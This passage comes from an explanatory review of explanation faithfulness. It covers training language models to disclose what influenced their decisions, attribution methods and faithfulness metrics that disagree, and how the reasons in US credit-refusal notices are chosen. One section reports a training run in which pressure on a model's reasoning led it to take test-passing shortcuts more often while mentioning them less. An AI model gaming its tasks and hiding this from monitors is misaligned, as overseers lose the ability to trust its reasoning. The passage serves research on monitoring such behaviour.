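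These were weighted sums over a few named features, and the model was asked for exactly those features. The "greyish" case is harder because a model asked an open question has to identify that an odd word mattered.

### Training models to disclose influences

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on this harder task. They inserted random words in one set of experiments and hints about the answer in another, and balanced the data so that half the insertions changed the decision.

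The researchers first trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. After training, the models' answers on new examples correlated much more strongly with the truth. For random words, the correlation rose from about −0.01 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But learning to detect these influences did not teach the models to cite them as reasons, and they mostly failed to mention them when asked to explain a decision.

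The models learned the second skill through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. A model got a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned an influential insertion or left out one that had no influence, and 0 otherwise. For random words, φ reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. For hints, the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607, but it gives the same figures for the yes-or-no training, so one pair may be a copying error.

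The skill carried over to question sets that the models had not trained on, with φ as high as 0.69, but it carried over poorly from one kind of insertion to the other. Llama trained on random words reached 0.18 on hints, while Llama trained on hints did not improve on random words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. Training a model to admit that a teacher's opinion swayed it may therefore not make it admit that an applicant's religion did.

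Cheah and colleagues found no sign that the models cheated by copying more of the question. The explanations became shorter, especially those that left out the insertion. A shorter explanation is less likely to include an unwarranted mention, but it also gives the reader less information.

A subtler problem is that the researchers identified the influential insertions before training and didn't recheck them as the model changed. Suppose "secretly" changed the original model's decision. If training makes the model more likely both to mention the word and to change its decision because of it, φ rises partly because the model's behaviour has changed. The paper doesn't measure how far decisions shifted, or whether the models got worse at the tasks. Recomputing the influences during training would keep them up to date, but it would require many more runs.

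### Training that acts on the written reasoning

Training can also make written reasons less faithful. Google examined how openly a model discussed the shortcuts it took in a training run that put direct pressure on its written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of getting a high grade without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

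If shortcuts grew in line with those signs, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Shortcuts left out of the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those discussed openly in it would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

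Cheah and colleagues' reward also acts on what a model writes, but it depends on a measured effect, so it penalizes failing to mention an influential word as much as an unwarranted mention. The pressure in the Google run seems to have favored silence whether or not the model had taken a shortcut.

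## Why accepted tests give opposite verdicts, and how to choose between them

Film A's Shapley values rank space films first, while removing one input at a time ranks the late hour and the cut-short session first. Both calculations are correct, but a data scientist who ran both would still have to decide which list to show.

### Attribution methods that disagree

Such conflicts are common at work. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 said they almost always run several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. The researchers measure the conflict by comparing the k most important inputs in each explanation:

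- feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k
- rank agreement = (number of inputs in both lists at the same position) / k

For film A at k = 3, Shapley values rank the inputs x1, x3, x4 and single removals rank them x3, x4, x1, with ties going to the lower-numbered input. Feature agreement is 1 because both lists contain the same inputs. Rank agreement is 0 because no input has the same position in both.

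Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on tables, news articles and photographs. For a news-topic classifier, the rank agreement between two methods' top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions, had a feature agreement of 0.95, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. The size of the area being scored seems to affect agreement, but the two pairs also used different methods.

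On the COMPAS data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input's value. The two pairs agreed poorly with each other, probably because the first pair measures local effects and the second measures contributions.

In a second study, 25 researchers and engineers compared pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They picked Kernel SHAP in 67% of disagreements and gradient × input in 7%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third were that the explanation matched intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to settle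 them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness, although faithfulness measures can also disagree.

### Faithfulness tests that disagree

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) compared four attribution methods and an edge detector on one small image classifier. They ran two tests, replacing pixels step by step and measuring the average drop in the classifier's score. The first test started with the pixels ranked most important, and the second with those ranked least important. A good map should produce a large drop in the first test and a small one in the second.

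The two tests ranked the methods in opposite orders. SHAP and gradient × input did best when the most important pixels were removed first. They did worst when the least important were removed first, and the edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier, was among the best. Tomsett and colleagues found two causes. First, edge-like maps mark flat areas of colour as unimportant, and filling those areas with the average colour destroys little information. Second, SHAP and gradient × input give negative values to pixels that count as evidence against the class, and the second test removes those pixels first. Removing them should raise the classifier's score, but on 59% of the images the classifier was already more than 99% confident, so its score could hardly rise. On images where its confidence was 80% or less, both methods beat a random order.

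Each test also ranked the methods inconsistently from one image to the next. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings for every image and 0 means chance agreement, the highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. An average over 10,000 images is therefore a poor guide to which method best explains a given image. These figures come from a single classifier, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that such problems can occur, without estimating how often.

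Tests also disagree on text. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives the example of a classifier given "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME ranked first of four methods on a test that counts how many of the top-ranked words must be removed before the predicted label changes, but last on sufficiency.

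For prose explanations, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two faithfulness tests gave different verdicts on 36% to 54% of about 310 common-sense questions across four language models. The average was 48%, close to the 50% expected if each verdict were a coin flip.

### Testing the tests

Chan and colleagues proposed a way to grade the tests themselves, which they call diagnosticity:

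diagnosticity = share of pairs in which the test gives the better score to the more faithful explanation

They built 8,000 pairs of explanations for each data set and classifier. Each pair had one explanation from a method such as LIME and one made of random numbers, and they assumed the first was more faithful. For a BERT classifier, comprehensiveness rated the first as more faithful in 77% of pairs and sufficiency did so in 74%. A test that checks only whether deleting the top word changes the label did so in 8%. Its score is this low because deleting either explanation's top word usually leaves the label unchanged, and a tie counts as a failure.

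Chan and colleagues conclude that researchers should use comprehensiveness and sufficiency. But in constructing their pairs, they assumed that a real method is very likely to beat random numbers, and Basu and Chakraborty later found cases where it didn't. The comparison also favored comprehensiveness, because one of the methods in the pairs scores each word by how much the probability drops when that word is deleted.

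It is safer to compare tests on models whose true reasons are known. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) started with a logistic regression, where each input's contribution is its value times its weight. They then shuffled a growing share of these correct explanations among the cases, which should make measured faithfulness fall steadily. It did when they used an ablation curve, which tracks the model's performance as inputs are disturbed in order of importance, but not when they used PGI, the prediction gap on important features.

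PGI measures sensitivity, whereas the shuffling made the contributions wrong. The weights are the same for every case, so an explanation taken from another case still tends to name inputs with large weights, and PGI should fall only slightly. The result may therefore not be a fault in PGI.

In the same paper, Barr and colleagues report a result that is harder to explain away. They used PGI to compare baselines for integrated gradients on a spam data set. The winner depended on k, the number of inputs that received noise, and there is no theoretical basis for choosing k. One baseline won up to k = 11, a second from 12 to 41, and a third after that.

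Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees to classify images and used four metrics to score explanations read directly from the trees. These explanations are faithful by construction, so a low score is evidence against the metric. Shanklin and colleagues quote the study's conclusion that the metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

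Language models have no readable formula, so Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edit the facts that models rely on. In one example, they edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another copy to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. For the first copy, a faithfulness test should score this explanation higher than one that cites London.

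They ran seven tests on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using four tasks, and every test often failed to beat a random baseline. Tests that return a number did better than those that return only pass or fail. Ties probably account for some of the failures. For instance, a test that inserts a random adjective into the question and looks for it in the explanation can't distinguish the Berlin explanation from the London one. The main experiments made the edits by adding text to the prompt and used explanations written to fit each edit, so the results depend on the model having used the added fact. Even so, these pairs are easier to tell apart than those in real use, so a test that can't separate them is poor evidence about a subtler case.

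### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

Some tests go beyond asking which inputs matter and check the numbers in an attribution. Explanation infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats the numbers as predictions of what the score will do:

infidelity = average of [ φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)) ]²

Here x is the case, s is the score, φ is the list of attributions and I is a change subtracted from the inputs. The attributions predict that the score will drop by φ·I, and the actual drop is s(x) − s(x − I). Low values are good. When inputs are either on or off, φ·I is the sum of the attributions for the inputs switched off.

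Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt and colleagues (2020), removes random, fixed-size groups of inputs and calculates the correlation between the resulting drop in the model's output and the sum of the group's attributions. High values are good.

The table shows the results of both tests on two explanations of film A's score for the viewer whose inputs are all 1. One explanation lists the Shapley values, and the other lists how much the score drops when each input is removed on its own.

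| Test | Inputs removed | Shapley values: 2, −1, 1.5, 1.5 | Single drops: 2, −1, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (low is good) | one at a time | 1.125 | 0 |
| Infidelity (low is good) | every combination | 1.125 | 2.25 |
| Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | one at a time | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | two at a time | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The single drops necessarily score better when inputs are removed one at a time, because they are the measured results of those same removals. They score worse once the test includes removing groups, because they count the joint effect of x3 and x4 twice. Each formula therefore gives opposite verdicts on the same two explanations, depending on which removals it includes.

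The formulas also differ in their sensitivity to scale. Multiplying every Shapley value by ten leaves the correlations unchanged but raises the infidelity for single removals from about 1 to 173.

### Three choices behind a test

Shanklin and colleagues propose a common form for such tests. Anyone who designs one makes three choices:

1. Comparisons: which altered cases to compare with the real one.
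2. Assessment: which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
3. Aggregation: how to combine the results of all the comparisons into one score.

In symbols, Faith(e) = A[ℓ(ω)], where e is the explanation, ω is a comparison drawn from a chosen distribution, ℓ assesses the model's response to it, and A combines the assessments. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing tests in this form and proved that each rewritten version ranks every pair of explanations as the original does. Here are six of them:

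| Test | Comparisons | Favourable response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | remove the named inputs | the score drops | none needed |
| Sufficiency | keep only the named inputs | the score stays high | none needed |
| AOPC | disturb the top 1, 2, 3… inputs | the score drops | average |
| PGI | add noise to the top inputs | the score moves either way | average |
| Infidelity | make random changes of a chosen kind | the drop is close to the prediction | average |
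| Faithfulness correlation | remove random groups of fixed size | the drop follows the sum of attributions | correlation |

In this form, comprehensiveness and AOPC differ only in their comparisons, while AOPC and PGI differ mainly in whether the direction of the change matters. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* shows how much the first choice, which inputs to change, matters, since one of its two tests replaces the most important pixels and the other the least important. The form doesn't cover ROAR or tests that change a latent state.

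### Three explanations and three winners

Shanklin and colleagues also constructed a case in which three standard tests each rank a different explanation best. The model has four on/off inputs, and the case to explain has all of them on, with a score of 20. Switching off only the first input lowers the score by 12, and switching off only the second, third or fourth lowers it by 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Each of the three explanations assigns numbers to the inputs and names the two with the highest numbers. The infidelity test switches off one input at a time.

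| Attributions | Inputs named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single input. But inputs 1 and 2 have very poor sufficiency because they produce a score of only 1 by themselves, whereas inputs 2 and 3 produce 7. Removing inputs 3 and 4 leaves only inputs 1 and 2, so the score falls from 20 to 1, and the third explanation therefore does best on comprehensiveness.

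The model in the example is well behaved. Switching on an input never lowers the score, and the calculation involves no sampling or noise.

### One requirement, left incomplete

Shanklin and colleagues argue that all these tests express a single requirement, and that the requirement doesn't contain enough detail to pick one of them. Spelled out, the argument has these steps:

1. An explanation is faithful if it makes an accurate claim about the model's behaviour.
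2. Nobody can judge accuracy without a definite claim to check.
3. An attribution or a list of named inputs doesn't settle what it claims. "Debt and income" could mean that the decision depended on those inputs or that they were enough to produce it. A list of numbers could be a forecast of what happens when inputs change, or only an order of importance.
4. The demand for accuracy doesn't settle the claim either.
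5. So someone has to complete the requirement by deciding what the explanation claims, for which comparisons, and how strictly it must hold.
6. Existing tests differ in exactly these decisions, so their conflicts come from completing one requirement in different ways.

The third step is the most open to question, since a Shapley value has an exact definition. But if the value meant only what that definition states, every correctly calculated Shapley value would be faithful and the test would be empty. Sarpong and Commey note the same problem with checking whether attributions add up to the change in score, which methods built to have that property pass trivially. Applicants and doctors also read an explanation as a reason, not as a statement about averages over orderings. The third step is correct that the list alone doesn't settle which kind of reason it is.

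### Rival readings of the conflict

The tests could instead conflict because people hold competing concepts of faithfulness, just as they disagree about what makes a decision fair. Shanklin and colleagues reply that the eight tests share a standard, because they all use the model's scores on real and altered inputs to evaluate an explanation.

This reply is weaker than it seems, because Shanklin and colleagues' framework admits only tests that work this way. The film recommender and the lookup table that copies its scores are identical by every such test, yet some people would call "You probably want something short" faithful to the first and not the second. That dispute is about which facts count toward faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues themselves give a requirement about internal computation as an example of a rival concept. Their conclusion holds up well for attributions and selected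 inputs, the only cases they apply it to. For explanations that cite latent states, the view that the tests reflect competing concepts of faithfulness looks right.

Noise in measuring a single quantity can't fully explain why the tests disagree. If it could, better measurement would make them agree, but every figure in the four-input example is exact and the three winners still differ.

Noise is still a problem. Tomsett and colleagues changed the ranking of methods by replacing pixels with random colours instead of the average colour. Deleting inputs can also produce cases unlike anything in the training data. Zaman and Srivastava's results are worse, because the tests failed at a job everyone agrees on. A test that suits its purpose may still measure badly, so researchers need to check both that the test is suitable and that it measures well.

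Tomsett and colleagues advise developers to use several tests, which is sensible because a conflict between them shows that the explanation supports some claims and not others. Averaging the results would lose that information. In the four-input example, the second explanation has the best average rank, but that average doesn't answer any question about the model. It is better to decide what the reader needs to know and use the test that checks it.

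### What US law requires of a credit refusal

Credit refusals in the United States are a good test of this advice, because the explanation has a legal form and known purposes. The notice of principal reasons that lenders must send, called an adverse action notice, dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B puts the law into effect, and its official interpretation adds detail. According to Shanklin and colleagues, it contains these rules:

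- The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- If the lender uses a scoring system, the notice may cite only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.
- No single method of selecting the reasons is compulsory. One acceptable method names the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the passing score. Another uses the average of all applicants.

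The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issues Regulation B, said in 2022 that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025 and removed a rule on discriminatory effects from the regulation in 2026, but the duty remains.

These rules exclude a reason equivalent to "It is popular" for film A, because the model never scored popularity. They also exclude a notice like the narrative that phi-2 wrote for a loan officer, which left out the loan amount, by far the largest factor. A notice needs no numbers, so a test that grades the exact size of each attribution would be stricter than the law.

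The notice must also serve two purposes. Congress wanted it to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons, and to show applicants where they fell short so that they could improve, or correct a mistake in their records.

### Choosing the baseline

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed in 2022 and the bank later sought to patent. The procedure groups related inputs into factors, such as several measures of credit history. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference profile among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

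The choice of profile can change the reasons. Suppose each late payment adds 1 to a risk score and each year of credit history subtracts 0.25, and an applicant has three late payments and five years of history.

| Approved reference profile | Share of late payments | Share of short history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely approved: 1 late payment, 6 years | 2 | 0.25 | late payments |
| Very strong: 0 late payments, 20 years | 3 | 3.75 | short history |

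Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and the first method in the official interpretation uses people at or just above the passing score. The notice is also meant to educate applicants, who need to know what kept them from qualifying and don't need to match the strongest customers. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a profile, though its example uses a favourable one at the 75th percentile of each input.

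This argument depends more on the purposes than on the law, because the official interpretation also accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants. A lender could therefore choose a different baseline and still comply.

### Two factors that matter only together

How to treat joint effects is harder to settle. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Delinquency (missed payments) adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

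| Factor | Shapley share | Drop in risk if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, so a notice limited to two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the applicant needs to lose 3.5 points to qualify, reducing utilisation alone would be enough, but correcting just one of the listed factors would not. If the utilisation figure is a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

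Dividing the attribution credit could also undermine the aim of discouraging discrimination. If the lender had illegally scored marital status, and it had the same role as utilisation in this example, dividing the credit would keep it out of the notice even though the refusal might have depended on it.

Ranking factors by what each correction achieves alone is no cure. It would name short history and high utilisation, and correcting both lowers the risk by 4, no more than correcting one. Different tests recommend different notices:

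| Notice names | Total Shapley share | Drop if both are corrected | Risk that the two produce alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Short history and utilisation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Utilisation and delinquency | 5 | 7 | 3 |

The second column of numbers is comprehensiveness, and the last notice does best on that test. An applicant who intends to fix everything on the list would want that notice. The last column corresponds to sufficiency, and the first notice does best there, as it does on Shapley shares.

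Correcting one factor at a time can also miss a factor altogether. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. They therefore don't offer a replacement rule. They conclude that dividing joint effects has a good rationale, because it avoids counting the same 4 points twice, but that a lender using it still has to explain why a fair division of credit should decide which reasons an applicant sees. Regulation B doesn't address that question.

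A lender also needs to justify how it groups inputs. If it combined history and utilisation into one factor called "credit profile", that factor would get all 4 points and come first in the notice, even though the model, the applicant and the baseline were the same. Two lenders could send different reasons for identical decisions, and each could defend its list as the principal reasons. Bordt and colleagues' warning about interested parties applies here, because a lender that makes these choices after seeing the results can pick the reasons that are hardest to contest. Shanklin and colleagues want the choices reported with their justification. Fixing them before the first refusal would also stop a lender from tailoring them to an applicant.
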